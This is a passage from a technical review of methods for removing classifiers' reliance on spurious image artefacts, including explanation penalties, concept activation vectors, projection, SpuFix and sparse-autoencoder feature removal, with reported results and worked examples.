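| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The new penalty gave the best results, but the gains were small, and leaving the patched images out of training gave about half the same improvement. The gradient penalty made results clearly worse. It needed so much memory that the researchers had to use small batches and could not search widely for good settings, so poor tuning may explain part of the harm.

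None of these columns directly measures reliance on the patches. The dangerous case is a malignant lesion with a patch beside it, which a model that relies on patches would classify as benign. The collection contained no such images, and the experiment did not create any. The heat maps did show less weight on the patches after correction.

The corrected network, like the uncorrected one, had also learned to use rulers as a shortcut. Nobody had masked the rulers, which by the researchers' rough count appeared in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones.

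### Corrections from an expert

The methods described so far require someone to specify the wrong reasons before training starts. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) proposed collecting them in a dialogue with the user. Their program, CAIPI, picks an image, predicts its label and shows the user an explanation of the prediction. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant part. The program then updates the model and picks another image.

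CAIPI obtains its explanations from LIME, which switches parts of an image on and off and fits a linear approximation to the resulting changes in output. CAIPI turns each correction into new training examples instead of a gradient penalty. It copies the image, replaces the marked part with random values or values from other images, and keeps the label. In the linear model, two such copies have the same x₁ and the same label but different values of x₂. Their outputs can agree only if w₂ = 0, so the copies push the model towards the same result as the penalty. They also work for models without gradients, and they change the artefact by a large amount, which avoids the flat spots of the curve.

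Teso and Kersting tested the copies on 70,000 small pictures of clothing with grey decoy squares in the corners. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy per training image and 85% with three or five. The gradient penalty also reached 85%. A simulated user marked the squares on every training image without mistakes, so the test involved no real dialogue.

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) worked with a plant biologist. They had 2,410 images of sugar-beet leaf discs lying on agar, a nutrient jelly. Of the discs, 504 were healthy and 1,906 came from plants infected with a leaf-spot fungus. One network was trained on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths beyond the visible range. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for the two classes, was 99%.

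The researchers found this suspiciously high and used a version of SpRAy to group the network's heat maps. For infected leaves, the network was using the agar, even when the spots on the leaf were clearly visible. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently.

The biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason, so the mask covered everything except the leaf. The researchers then retrained the network from its original starting weights with a modified version of the gradient penalty. Instead of the pixels, it penalises the gradient with respect to the activations h of the last convolutional layer, the last layer that still has a spatial layout:

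λ Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂h_d Σ_k c_k log p_k)².

The factor c_k compensates for unequal class sizes. This layer also provides the heat maps known as Grad-CAM, which the biologist had inspected.

The collection had no test images free of the artefact, so the researchers made some by replacing the background with a uniform value, either the average of all background areas or the average of whole images.

| Balanced accuracy of the hyperspectral network | No penalty | With penalty |
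|---|---|---|
| Original test images | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the background average | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the whole-image average | 50% | 82% |

The network trained without the penalty did no better than chance on one of the altered sets. Adding the penalty lowered its score by 4 points on the original images, where the agar still helped, and raised it by 6 and 32 points on the altered sets. This is good evidence that the penalty reduced the network's reliance on the agar. The penalty may not have ended that reliance, because the corrected network still did 8 to 13 points worse on the altered images than on the originals, even though its heat maps now lay entirely on the leaf. Part of this gap may come from the artificial look of the altered images.

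A second network, which received ordinary colour images, was harder to correct. No value of λ that the researchers tried, from 0.1 to 1,000, produced acceptable heat maps in every run. Accuracy on the original images fell from 89% to 87%. A penalty can discourage a model from using an artefact, but the model also needs something else to learn from. The researchers suggest that the hyperspectral network could switch to signs of disease at wavelengths that ordinary colour images lack.

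Schramowski and colleagues also returned to the horse photographs with the copyright tag, using five classes from the collection and penalising input gradients on the tag. The heat maps stopped highlighting the tag, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Because the test images still contained the tag, accuracy could have fallen because the classifier no longer used it, because the penalty also harmed its use of other features, or both. Testing on images with the tag edited out could have separated these explanations.

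Penalising a late layer using a mask drawn on the image works only if each position in that layer still describes the same part of the image. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, replaced the activations at an artefact's location with those from a matched image without it, one layer at a time. In early layers this largely undid the artefact's effect on the prediction, but in late layers it often did not, because the influence had spread to other positions. A late-layer penalty on the background could therefore miss background information that has spread to the leaf's positions.

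### Penalising the gradient around each image

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address the flat spots directly. They penalise the largest gradient anywhere in a region around the image, where the region contains every version that differs from the original only inside the mask and by at most ε:

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all changes ξ with ‖ξ‖ < ε.

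Here ℓ is the classification loss, m is the mask, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

The paper bounds how far the output can move when the artefact changes. The original penalty controls the slope at the training image but not how the slope changes further away. If the masked gradient never exceeds δ anywhere in the region, then by the mean value theorem, a change of size at most ε inside the mask moves the output by at most δε. The paper's bound, δε(1 + ε/2), is looser, and its derivation treats a small gradient as proof of small curvature. That step fails in general, since a tiny, rapid ripple can have a gentle slope and high curvature, but the δε bound does not need it.

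On the curve 3x² − 2x³, a region of radius 0.5 around each training point covers the whole interval from 0 to 1. The largest gradient is then 1.5, so the penalty is no longer zero. With a radius of 0.1, the guarantee covers only the stretches from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.9 to 1. A model could stay flat there, rise steeply in between, and still rely fully on the artefact without any penalty. The protection works only if the radius ε is large enough to span the difference between an image with the artefact and one without it.

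Finding the exact maximum is intractable for a real network, so Ghitu and colleagues offer three approximations. The first tries random changes and keeps the one that gives the largest value. The second searches for such a change step by step, as adversarial attacks on neural networks do. Both can miss the true maximum. The third, certified method replaces each masked pixel with a range of values and calculates a range that must contain the gradient. This overestimates the maximum, so the true value is guaranteed not to exceed the estimate.

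However, the formulas for these approximations measure the largest change in the gradient, not its largest size. In the linear model the gradient never changes, so the largest change is zero no matter how large w₂ is. Bounding reliance therefore also requires a penalty on the gradient at the image itself.

The researchers compared the methods on several datasets. Each cell gives average group accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

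| Images | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Certified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with decoy squares | 63.9 / 22.4 | 92.2 / 85.4 | 97.0 / 94.7 |
| Skin images with decoy squares | 50.3 / 48.4 | 68.4 / 68.3 | 78.2 / 78.1 |
| Skin lesions with real patches | 82.0 / 51.7 | 72.5 / 63.0 | 85.4 / 71.5 |
| Plant leaves on agar | 70.8 / 52.5 | 74.5 / 64.8 | 82.7 / 82.3 |

The certified version beat the gradient penalty on both measures every time. On the real skin lesions, the gradient penalty helped the worst group but lowered average accuracy by more than nine points, while the certified version improved both. Random sampling did even better on those images, with 87.3% average accuracy and 78.2% in the worst group. The margin over the strongest earlier method, which combines the gradient penalty with a direct limit on changes in the output, was sometimes small. On the skin lesions, for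 example, that method reached 70.9% in the worst group. The skin groups were benign with a patch, benign without one, and malignant, so malignant lesions with a patch were again missing.

The researchers used the step-by-step search on a larger, 18-layer network and ImageNet photographs with marked artefacts. Accuracy stayed at 99.1%. A score comparing sensitivity to the object with sensitivity to the artefact rose from 48.5 to 68.5, while the gradient penalty raised it to 51.6. The certified version is harder to scale because its ranges become very wide in large networks. Its accuracy also fell quickly when the researchers changed the number of layers.

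Their tests also showed that, on the decoy digits, the accuracy of the earlier methods depended strongly on the amount of weight decay but hardly on how many training images had masks. Weight decay shrinks every weight, whether it helps detect the object or the artefact. Some of the improvement credited to explanation penalties may therefore have come from weight decay, or have needed it. The certified version worked on these digits without weight decay and failed only when there were no masks.

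### Concept masks for vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into small squares and passes information between them through a mechanism called attention. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, 2026) correct these models after ordinary training, using masks that no one has to draw.

A language model first proposes visible features for each class, such as a long beak or wings for a bird. A segmentation program, GroundedSAM, then searches for each feature in 30 images per class, and the researchers discard features that it finds in too few images. The mask M for each fine-tuning image is the combined area of the remaining features. The researchers argue that outlining the whole object is too coarse, because some parts identify a class much better than others.

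The explanation is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers. It gives each position p a relevance R_p between 0 and 1, and the alignment loss is

L_align = −(0.5/|M|) Σ_{p in M} log R_p − (1.2/|M̄|) Σ_{p not in M} log(1 − R_p),

where |M| and |M̄| are the numbers of positions inside and outside the mask. The loss falls as relevance rises on the concepts and drops elsewhere. It thus demands high relevance in the right places, which Ross and colleagues had avoided.

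On its own, this loss produces maps that closely match the masks while accuracy collapses. A network can evidently learn to give the desired explanation without classifying well. To prevent this, Elisha and colleagues add a loss that holds the model to its own current prediction for each image, and minimise

L = 0.8 L_align + 0.2 L_cls.

This second loss uses no correct labels. If the model has mislabelled an image because of an artefact, it reinforces the mistake.

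Fine-tuning used only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. Accuracy improved for three transformers on five collections that differ from the training data, including sketches, artworks and objects photographed from unusual angles. It also improved on classes left out of the fine-tuning, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images largely held up. These tests are broader than those with decoy squares, but the images differ from the training data in many ways at once, so a model could do better on sketches without relying less on a particular artefact.

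Automatic concepts can also cause the mask to include an artefact. Elisha and colleagues deliberately allow useful context, such as water as evidence for a duck, but water is the artefact in the Waterbirds images.

### The cost of masks

Each image the penalty covers needs a mask. Drawing masks by hand is slow, and Schramowski and colleagues name annotation time as a limit of their approach. Ghitu and colleagues found that masks on 20% of the training images could be enough. In their tests, the quality of the masks mattered more than the number. Masks that were too large did the most harm, because the penalty then also applied to the object, while masks that were too small did little harm.

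Automatic masks save labour but introduce their own errors. To mask the skin patches, Rieger and colleagues divided each image into regions and selected those whose colour differed strongly from typical Caucasian skin. This rule might well mark healthy skin on a darker patient or miss a skin-coloured patch. Masks also don't help with artefacts that nobody has noticed, like the rulers. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that suppressing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another.

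Some artefacts, such as colour, are not confined to a region that can be masked. Rieger and colleagues gave each class of handwritten digit its own colour during training and inverted the colours in the test set. Accuracy without a penalty was 0.2%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, and the gradient penalty did not improve it. They then penalised the contribution of single pixels, reasoning that one pixel is enough to identify a colour but not a shape. This raised accuracy to 31.0%, which is still poor for digits that are easy to read.

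A colour cast in a hospital's images poses the same problem. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) note in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that masking out everything but the object cannot cleanly remove it.

A two-pixel example shows why a larger mask does not help. Suppose a cast adds the same amount to both pixels. The model f = x₁ − x₂ detects an edge and ignores the cast, because the added amounts cancel. The model f = ½x₁ + ½x₂ measures overall brightness and responds fully to the cast. With a mask over both pixels, the gradient penalty is 2λ for the edge detector and only 0.5λ for the brightness detector, so it favours the wrong model. A penalty of λ(w₁ + w₂)² would correctly favour the edge detector, with a value of 0 compared with λ for the brightness detector. This penalty targets the direction in which all the pixels change together, which a mask cannot specify because it only selects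 individual pixels.

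## Removing an artefact from the model's internal representation

A colour cast that no mask can isolate may correspond to a single direction in a layer's activations, which a concept activation vector (CAV) can estimate. Anders and colleagues used CAVs to build a family of correction methods called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). To use them, a developer needs to know which images contain the artefact, but not where it appears in them. Identifying those images can still be hard, and clustering often mislabelled images in Delzer and Bender's tests.

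### Fitting the direction

The usual way to fit a CAV is to train a linear classifier, most often a support vector machine, on images of one class. The classifier uses an image's activations, a, to predict a label, q, which is 1 if the artefact is present and 0 if not. Its weight vector becomes the CAV.

This vector separates the two sets of images well, but *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that it can point in a different direction from the change the artefact causes, because a classifier also puts weight on unrelated activations if they help to cancel noise.

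Suppose a layer has two units. The artefact adds 1 to the first unit, and an unrelated feature n, such as the brightness of the scene, adds the same amount to both:

a = (q + n, n).

The artefact's true direction is (1, 0), but a classifier can detect the artefact better by subtracting the second unit from the first, which leaves exactly q. Its weight vector is then (1, −1), which identifies the artefact perfectly but points 45 degrees away from the true direction.

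Differences in scale cause a similar error. If the values of the first unit were ten times larger, the artefact would change that unit ten times as much, but the classifier would need only a tenth of the weight on it. Pahde and colleagues prove that the scale error occurs with logistic regression, and that the noise error occurs with both logistic regression and support vector machines. Rescaling the activations before fitting helps, but researchers often skip this step.

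The proposed remedy reverses the regression, so that it predicts the activations from q. The best slope for each unit is its covariance with q divided by the variance of q, and these slopes together form the pattern CAV:

v = cov(a, q) / var(q).

In the example, n is unrelated to q, so it drops out of the covariance and v = (1, 0). In general, if a share p of the images contains the artefact, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the mean activations with and without it, and the variance is p(1 − p). The pattern CAV is therefore the mean activation with the artefact minus the mean activation without it, and it has no settings to tune.

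A difference of means includes anything besides the artefact that differs between the two sets of images. Anders and colleagues found that in ImageNet's class of stoles, which are shawl-like garments, all the photographs with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole. No fitting method could separate the corners from the stole using those images alone. The researchers also fitted a CAV to shirt collars in pictures of men, and its heat maps partly highlighted uncovered ears.

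When researchers can insert the artefact themselves, they can compare the CAV with the change the artefact causes in the model's internal representation. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues did this in *From Hope to Safety* for three artefacts in VGG-16, a 16-layer network. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity between the CAV and the average change was above 0.9 for pattern CAVs and below 0.6 for CAVs taken from classifiers. Yet heat maps of what each CAV responded to looked equally good for both kinds, so a convincing heat map doesn't show that the direction is right.

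Classifier vectors were still better at recognising which images contained the artefact, so it can make sense to use a classifier vector to find those images and a different vector to correct the model.

### Four ways to use the direction

The simplest method, projection, removes the direction from the activations. Let v have length 1, and let z be the mean activation of images without the artefact. The method replaces a with

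a′ = a − v [v · (a − z)].

The part in square brackets is how far the image lies from the clean average along v. Subtracting it gives every image the same value along v and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. The later layers then process a′ with their original weights, so the method needs no training.

After projection, no movement along v, however large, can change the output. This is a stronger guarantee than a gradient penalty offers, but it applies to v and not to the artefact itself. In the example, v is the classifier vector (1, −1) scaled to length 1. Projection turns the artefact's true effect, (1, 0), into (0.5, 0.5). Half of the effect remains in the first unit, and the second unit, which did not respond to the artefact before, now does.

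Augmentation uses the same formula but takes z from the images that contain the artefact, so it adds the artefact to the activations. The developer then fine-tunes the later layers on these altered activations, where the artefact predicts the class less well. The CAV's layer and all earlier layers must stay frozen, or v would no longer describe the artefact. Anders and colleagues regard this as real unlearning because the later layers can learn to use other features, whereas projection only suppresses the artefact.

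If every image receives the artefact, all activations have the same value along v. A linear output layer could then keep its weight on v and offset the effect with its constant term, so the loss would not penalise that weight. In their tests inside the network, Anders and colleagues instead added the artefact to a random half of the activations, which leaves a weaker correlation between artefact and class. If 20% of one class and no other images originally had the artefact, 60% of that class and 50% of the other classes have it afterwards.

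Dreyer and colleagues penalise the use of the direction explicitly. Their loss is

L = L_cls + λ (∇f · v)²,

where L_cls is the classification loss and ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's activations. The product ∇f · v is the slope of the output along v. For a linear output w · a, the penalty is λ(w · v)², which is the form that favoured the edge detector in the two-pixel example of a colour cast. The layers up to and including the CAV's layer must again stay frozen. Like the input-gradient penalty, it controls only the local slope.

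With several classes, f is a weighted sum of the class scores. The developer can choose weights that penalise only one class, or give each class a random sign for each image. Random signs work better than setting all the weights to 1, perhaps because equal weights can let opposite effects cancel. Suppose the artefact raises one class score with a slope of 1 and lowers another with a slope of −1. With equal weights, the slopes sum to zero and so does the penalty. With random signs, the sum is 2, 0, 0 or −2, so the squared penalty averages 2.

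The last method applies projection only when a condition holds. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) first run the model as usual, then check the condition, such as whether the model predicted the class linked to the artefact or whether a separate classifier detects the artefact. If the condition holds, they project the activations and run the later layers again. In their example, hurdles are an artefact in pictures of horses. The direction for hurdles may overlap with the direction for stripes, so removing it from every image could make zebras harder to recognise.

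| Method | What it does | Training | Frozen layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection (P-ClArC) | Sets every image to the clean average along v | None | All |
| Augmentation (A-ClArC) | Adds the artefact along v during training | Fine-tuning | Up to and including the CAV's layer |
| Gradient penalty (RR-ClArC) | Penalises the slope of the output along v | Fine-tuning | Up to and including the CAV's layer |
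| Reactive projection (R-ClArC) | Projects only when a condition holds | None | All |

Dreyer and colleagues found that the penalty lengthened VGG-16's training by about 20%, while Ross and colleagues' penalty on the input gradient lengthened it by 73%. Augmentation took no longer than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Collateral damage in two dimensions

Projection is harmless to clean images only if their useful features are perpendicular to v. Suppose the feature that defines the task moves the activations along (1, 0), and the artefact moves them along (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and their dot product, or overlap, is 0.6. Projection subtracts 0.6 times the artefact direction from the task direction:

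(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48).

When the model's output is the first coordinate, the removal reduces the task feature's effect on it from 1 to 0.64 and the artefact's effect from 0.6 to 0. In general, the fraction of the task signal left in this output is 1 minus the square of the overlap, so the output loses 9% of the signal when the overlap is 0.3 and 81% when it is 0.9.

Fine-tuning can avoid this loss. For example, the output a₁ − 0.75a₂ rises by 1 with the task feature but does not change with the artefact (0.6 − 0.6 = 0). A penalty on the slope along v would push the later layers towards weights like these, whereas projection does not change the weights. However, the new weight vector has length 1.25 instead of 1, which makes the output more sensitive to noise. The weights must be larger when the two directions are closer, and no weights can separate the task feature from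 the artefact if their directions coincide.

### Artefacts in ImageNet

Anders and colleagues looked for artefacts in ImageNet with an extended version of SpRAy. They ranked the classes by how sharply their groups of attribution maps separated from one another and inspected the groups that stood out. A high rank was a good sign that a class had an artefact, but a low rank did not rule one out. They found:

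- a watermark in Chinese characters across pictures of cartons, and a smaller one in Latin letters that also appeared in many other classes;
- a watermark in the corner of pictures of garbage trucks;
- mannequin heads above stoles, as well as the rounded corners;
- the outlines of puzzle pieces over pictures of jigsaw puzzles;
- one digitally rendered laptop lid, repeated with different designs printed on it;
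- a grey border and watermark around mountain bikes;
- men's bare upper bodies in pictures of swimming trunks.

The bare upper bodies appeared in the third most distinct of 32 groups. The two more distinct groups contained good pictures of swimming trunks.

To test augmentation, the researchers fine-tuned VGG-16 on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the correction. Where they could add an artefact to images directly, they pasted it onto every validation image. The puzzle outlines made the uncorrected network's accuracy collapse, while the corrected network's accuracy recovered to about 50%. The correction also helped clearly with the Chinese characters and slightly with the mannequin heads. It made little or no difference for the garbage-truck watermark, the rounded corners and the Latin watermark, but these had little effect on the uncorrected network either. Accuracy on the original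 images did not visibly fall in any of these tests.

A mannequin head or a bare chest looks different in every photograph, so pasting one onto other images is a crude test. The researchers therefore also simulated artefacts by adding the CAV to the activations. In this test, augmentation worked very well for all four artefacts that they examined closely, again with no loss of accuracy on the original images. Projection also did well. With scores scaled so that the largest in each image is 1, adding the CAV for mannequin heads in one of the middle layers lowered the network's average score for the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48, and projection brought it back to 0.87. On unaltered images, projection changed the average scores by no more than 0.03.

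Tests that add the vector v, which the correction is built to remove, show only that the network has stopped responding to v. They would give the same result if v represented something other than the artefact. The researchers relied on heat maps for evidence that v matched the artefact. After augmentation, these showed less relevance on the puzzle outlines, the border and the mannequin heads. For a coloured pattern in pictures of ocarinas, the heat maps did not show the whole artefact losing relevance, even though the numerical test had looked just as good.

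The best layer for augmentation depended on the artefact. It was the input for the puzzle outlines and a late layer for mannequin heads, which vary much more in position and appearance.

Projection also had a side effect on a network trained to classify faces by gender, which used shirt collars as a sign of a man. The network's average probability for "male" on the test pictures was 0.51. It rose to 0.94 when the researchers added the collar's CAV, and projection then lowered it to 0.40, below its original value. Either the network had relied heavily on collars in the original pictures, or the CAV included other features common among men.

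Anders and colleagues do not expect projection to make a model generalise better, because it does not let the model learn other features. They see it mainly as a way to estimate more fairly how well a model performs without the artefact.

### Penalising the slope along the artefact's direction

Dreyer and colleagues tested reliance more directly by inserting artefacts into the images. They added a timestamp to ImageNet pictures of one class, the tench (a fish), and trained three networks. They then measured accuracy on clean test images and accuracy with a timestamp on every test image. In a second test, on photographs of celebrities, the task was to predict hair colour and the artefact was a shirt collar, which rarely appears with blond hair. They measured accuracy with this artefact on real photographs with collars, so those images may also differ from the clean ones in other ways.

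All the ClArC methods used pattern CAVs from the last convolutional layer. The table covers two of the networks, and each cell gives clean accuracy followed by artefact accuracy, in per cent.

| Correction | Timestamp, VGG-16 | Timestamp, EfficientNet-B0 | Collar, VGG-16 | Collar, EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 / 43.5 | 73.9 / 53.2 | 93.7 / 82.8 | 96.6 / 58.3 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 68.6 / 49.6 | 73.9 / 59.1 | 93.7 / 91.2 | 95.4 / 75.6 |
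| Projection | 68.3 / 62.6 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 96.8 / 55.0 |
| Augmentation | 67.7 / 60.9 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 96.7 / 60.6 |
| Penalty along v | 68.5 / 62.6 | 73.9 / 70.8 | 93.6 / 92.6 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

The penalty along v gave the best artefact accuracy in every column, though it tied with projection in one. For the timestamp, it narrowed the gap between clean and artefact accuracy from about 25 points to 6 in VGG-16, and from 21 to 3 in EfficientNet-B0. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points. Part of the remaining gap could be due to the timestamp hiding some of the picture. Removing reliance on collars lowered EfficientNet-B0's clean accuracy by 4.6 points, the largest loss from this penalty in the table.

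In VGG-16, projection worked as well as the penalty did on the timestamp, but it lowered clean accuracy by 37 points when used on collars. In EfficientNet-B0, it hardly worked on the timestamp at all. Anders and colleagues' finding that projection does not harm accuracy on clean images therefore does not hold in general.

The input-gradient penalty worked almost as well as the penalty along v on collars, which have a clear outline. It failed on an artefact without a clear outline. When the researchers brightened entire hand X-rays, it left VGG-16's artefact accuracy at 49.8%, while the penalty along v raised it to 77.7%.

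Dreyer and colleagues also measured the share of images with the artefact in which the output still had a positive slope along the CAV. This share should be about half for a network with no consistent reliance on the artefact. For the timestamp, it fell from 99% to 56% in EfficientNet-B0. The measure uses only the sign of each slope, so the share would also be half if the slopes were large but positive in half of the images and negative in the other half.

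Being able to correct a single class proved useful because some ImageNet classes, such as digital clocks, scoreboards and menus, legitimately depend on features that resemble a timestamp. Projection and augmentation noticeably lowered accuracy on these classes. The penalty had a similar effect when the researchers applied it to every class, but it did not noticeably lower accuracy when they applied it only to the score for "tench".

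The quality of the CAV also affected the results. Dreyer and colleagues got the highest artefact accuracy with pattern CAVs in each of their tests on VGG-16 with inserted artefacts. Pahde and colleagues found the same advantage in most of their tests, but in one case clean accuracy clearly dropped. They corrected ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, for a timestamp inserted into skin images. With a pattern CAV, artefact accuracy rose from 54% to 73%, but clean accuracy fell from 84% to 76%. With the classifier vectors, clean accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, but artefact accuracy reached only 60% at best. A badly aimed vector can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged because it corrects so little.

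The penalty weight λ involves a similar trade-off. Artefact accuracy rises with λ up to a point and then falls as the penalty begins to damage the model more generally.

### Correcting only some images

Bareeva and colleagues examined collateral damage using FunnyBirds, a collection of synthetic bird images in which a program can add or remove individual objects. In a two-class dataset, they added a green box to a third of the training images of class 0 and relabelled those images as class 1. The networks learned to predict class 1 whenever an image contained the box.

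In ResNet-18, a pattern CAV fitted to matched pairs of images, with and without the box, had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with the true change in activations. A CAV fitted to ordinary training images had a similarity of only 0.56. Classifier vectors had similarities of 0.10 and 0.04, making them nearly perpendicular to the true change. But even the best CAV overlapped with useful features. Clean images of class 1 birds activated it strongly, so removing its direction shifted their predictions towards class 0. In skin images, the CAV for light reflections also responded to pale skin and white patches, which could matter for a diagnosis.

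A second FunnyBirds dataset had ten classes. Half of the training images of class 0 each contained a random selection from ten background objects, so projection had to remove ten directions at once. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then on images with artefacts, in per cent. The reactive version acted only if the model predicted the class linked to the artefact and a detector found the artefact in the image.

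| Artefact and network | No correction | Projection | Reactive projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green box, ResNet-18 | 98.8 / 12.1 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 |
| Green box, VGG-16 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 59.9 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 |
| Green box, EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 91.6 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 |
| Ten objects, ResNet-18 | 93.3 / 100.0 | 3.6 / 100.0 | 93.3 / 100.0 |
| Ten objects, VGG-16 | 91.8 / 97.0 | 4.6 / 100.0 | 91.8 / 97.0 |
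| Ten objects, EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 / 97.0 | 10.7 / 0.0 | 83.4 / 1.5 |

Reactive projection protected clean accuracy in every case. With ten objects, ordinary projection left the networks no better than guessing, while the reactive version recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. Bareeva and colleagues saw the same pattern in skin images with three natural artefacts, where ordinary projection lowered clean accuracy by 16 to 34 points and the reactive version lowered it by less than one point.

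The evidence that it ended the models' reliance is much weaker. For the green box it succeeded only in ResNet-18, where artefact accuracy rose from 12.1% to 97.0%. In VGG-16 the accuracy figures did not change. The share of relevance that the heat maps placed on the box still fell from 22.7% to 11.3%, so the heat maps alone would have given the false impression that the correction was working.

The test with ten objects provides little evidence about reliance, because the objects appeared only with class 0, so using them led to the right answer. It does show that the reactive method preserves accuracy only on images it leaves uncorrected. In EfficientNet-B0, accuracy on images with the objects fell from 97.0% to 1.5%, nearly as low as with ordinary projection.

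The condition that triggers the correction also matters. In ResNet-18, checking only the predicted class did not help against the green box. The network predicted class 1 for clean birds of that class, which triggered the correction, and clean accuracy stayed at 40.1%. Checking for the box itself solved the problem. However, detectors can miss an artefact, which leaves the model uncorrected.

### Removing part of a class score

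In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) subtract the artefact's contribution from a single class score and leave the activations unchanged. They look for features they call harmful, which are enough on their own to make a model predict the class. For example, bird feeders appear in many ImageNet pictures of hummingbirds, and four classifiers labelled pictures of empty feeders "hummingbird". Some pictures of bees on a feeder also received this label. A feature can also appear in two classes but be more common in one. Water jets, for example, appear with both fireboats and fountains.

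The method starts from the last layer before the output. The score for class k is a sum of products, each an activation multiplied by its weight for that class, plus a constant. Rewriting these products in terms of their principal components over the training images of the class splits the score exactly:

f_k(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant.

Each α is the contribution of one component. For hummingbirds, one component corresponds to the feeder, which is fully visible in about 15% of the training images.

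To judge a component, a person looks at the five training images with the highest α, their heat maps, and a synthetic image made by starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to increase α. If the synthetic image shows a feeder but no bird, and the model confidently classifies it as a hummingbird, the feature is probably harmful. The synthetic images are readable because the researchers used a network trained to resist small adversarial changes, whereas the same procedure produces noise in an ordinary network.

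Checking ten components for each of the 1,000 classes took one person about 13 hours. After a second person reviewed the results, 322 spurious components remained, in 233 classes. The researchers then collected real photographs that showed the spurious feature without the class object, so anyone can test whether a classifier still predicts the class.

The correction, SpuFix, subtracts the positive contributions of the spurious components:

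corrected f_k(x) = f_k(x) − Σ max(α_l(x), 0).

If a picture scores 12 for "hummingbird" and the feeder component contributes 5, the corrected score is 7. If it contributes −2, the score stays at 12. The scores for all other classes stay the same, so feeders can still count as evidence for another class. A picture of a real hummingbird at a feeder also loses those 5 points and could then score higher for another class.

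SpuFix needs no retraining or new labels and can be transferred to other ImageNet classifiers. For each spurious component, Neuhaus and colleagues find the direction in the new model's weighted activations that has the greatest covariance with α over the training images of the class. Apart from its length, this direction is given by the pattern CAV's formula with the continuous value α in place of the label q. They report that SpuFix consistently reduced dependence on the harmful features, even in the strongest classifiers, with a negligible effect on test accuracy. The transfer assumes that the new model has learned the same feature, which was true of most of the features across a wide range of models.

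### Removing features found by sparse autoencoders

A CAV requires someone to name the artefact and collect examples. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of candidate features from the activations alone. It's a small network with two parts. An encoder turns an activation vector a into a much longer list z in which most entries are close to zero, and a decoder reconstructs a from z:

z = max(0, W₁a + b₁), â = W₂z + b₂.

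Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries in z. This is meant to make each entry stand for one recognisable feature. A developer could then remove an artefact by setting its entry to zero, decoding the result and passing it to the later layers.

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) tested this kind of edit on a network that sorts photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. A sparse autoencoder turned 768 activations at each of 49 image positions into 8,192 features, and its reconstructions preserved 99.8% of the variance. Sharma chose eight interpretable features, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. These parts are valid evidence for an aircraft type, so the experiment measured how much a single feature matters and did not try to correct a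 shortcut.

For each feature, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most and compared removing the feature with blurring those patches in the photographs.

| Change | Average fall in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature removed at one position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Feature removed everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Patch blurred | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Patch and its neighbours blurred | 4.503 | 22.0% |
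| Random patch and its neighbours blurred | 1.074 | 4.5% |

Blurring the area where a feature was strongest lowered the score about fifty times as much as removing that feature from the whole image. The blurred area contains more than one feature, and blurring can also confuse a network because it looks unnatural. But blurring a random area of the same size had a much smaller effect, so the features pointed to parts of the image that mattered. Sharma attributes the small effect of removing a feature to the network's use of evidence from many features and positions. Even the most influential of the eight features, which responded to the wings and engines of the Boeing 747, lowered the score by only 0.237 when removed from the whole image.

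The features were also less specific than their names suggest. The one for rear landing gear sometimes responded to engines, and the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly all came from Boeing 737s. If a network also spreads an artefact across several features, a developer would have to find and remove the whole group, and some of those features would probably also carry useful information. Sharma proposes removing groups of related features as a next step.

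## Retraining on altered or generated images

Developers can also correct a model by changing the images it learns from. This requires images in which the artefact no longer goes with the label, but no new loss or direction inside the network. A biased training set has few or none of these images. Teso and Kersting used an early method of making them, which was to copy images and fill the marked region with random values.

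### Removing the background

The simplest method is to black out everything outside the object. The network trains on m ⊙ x, where x is the image and the mask m is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. This removes artefacts outside the object, such as a hospital tag in the corner or a ruler beside a mole.

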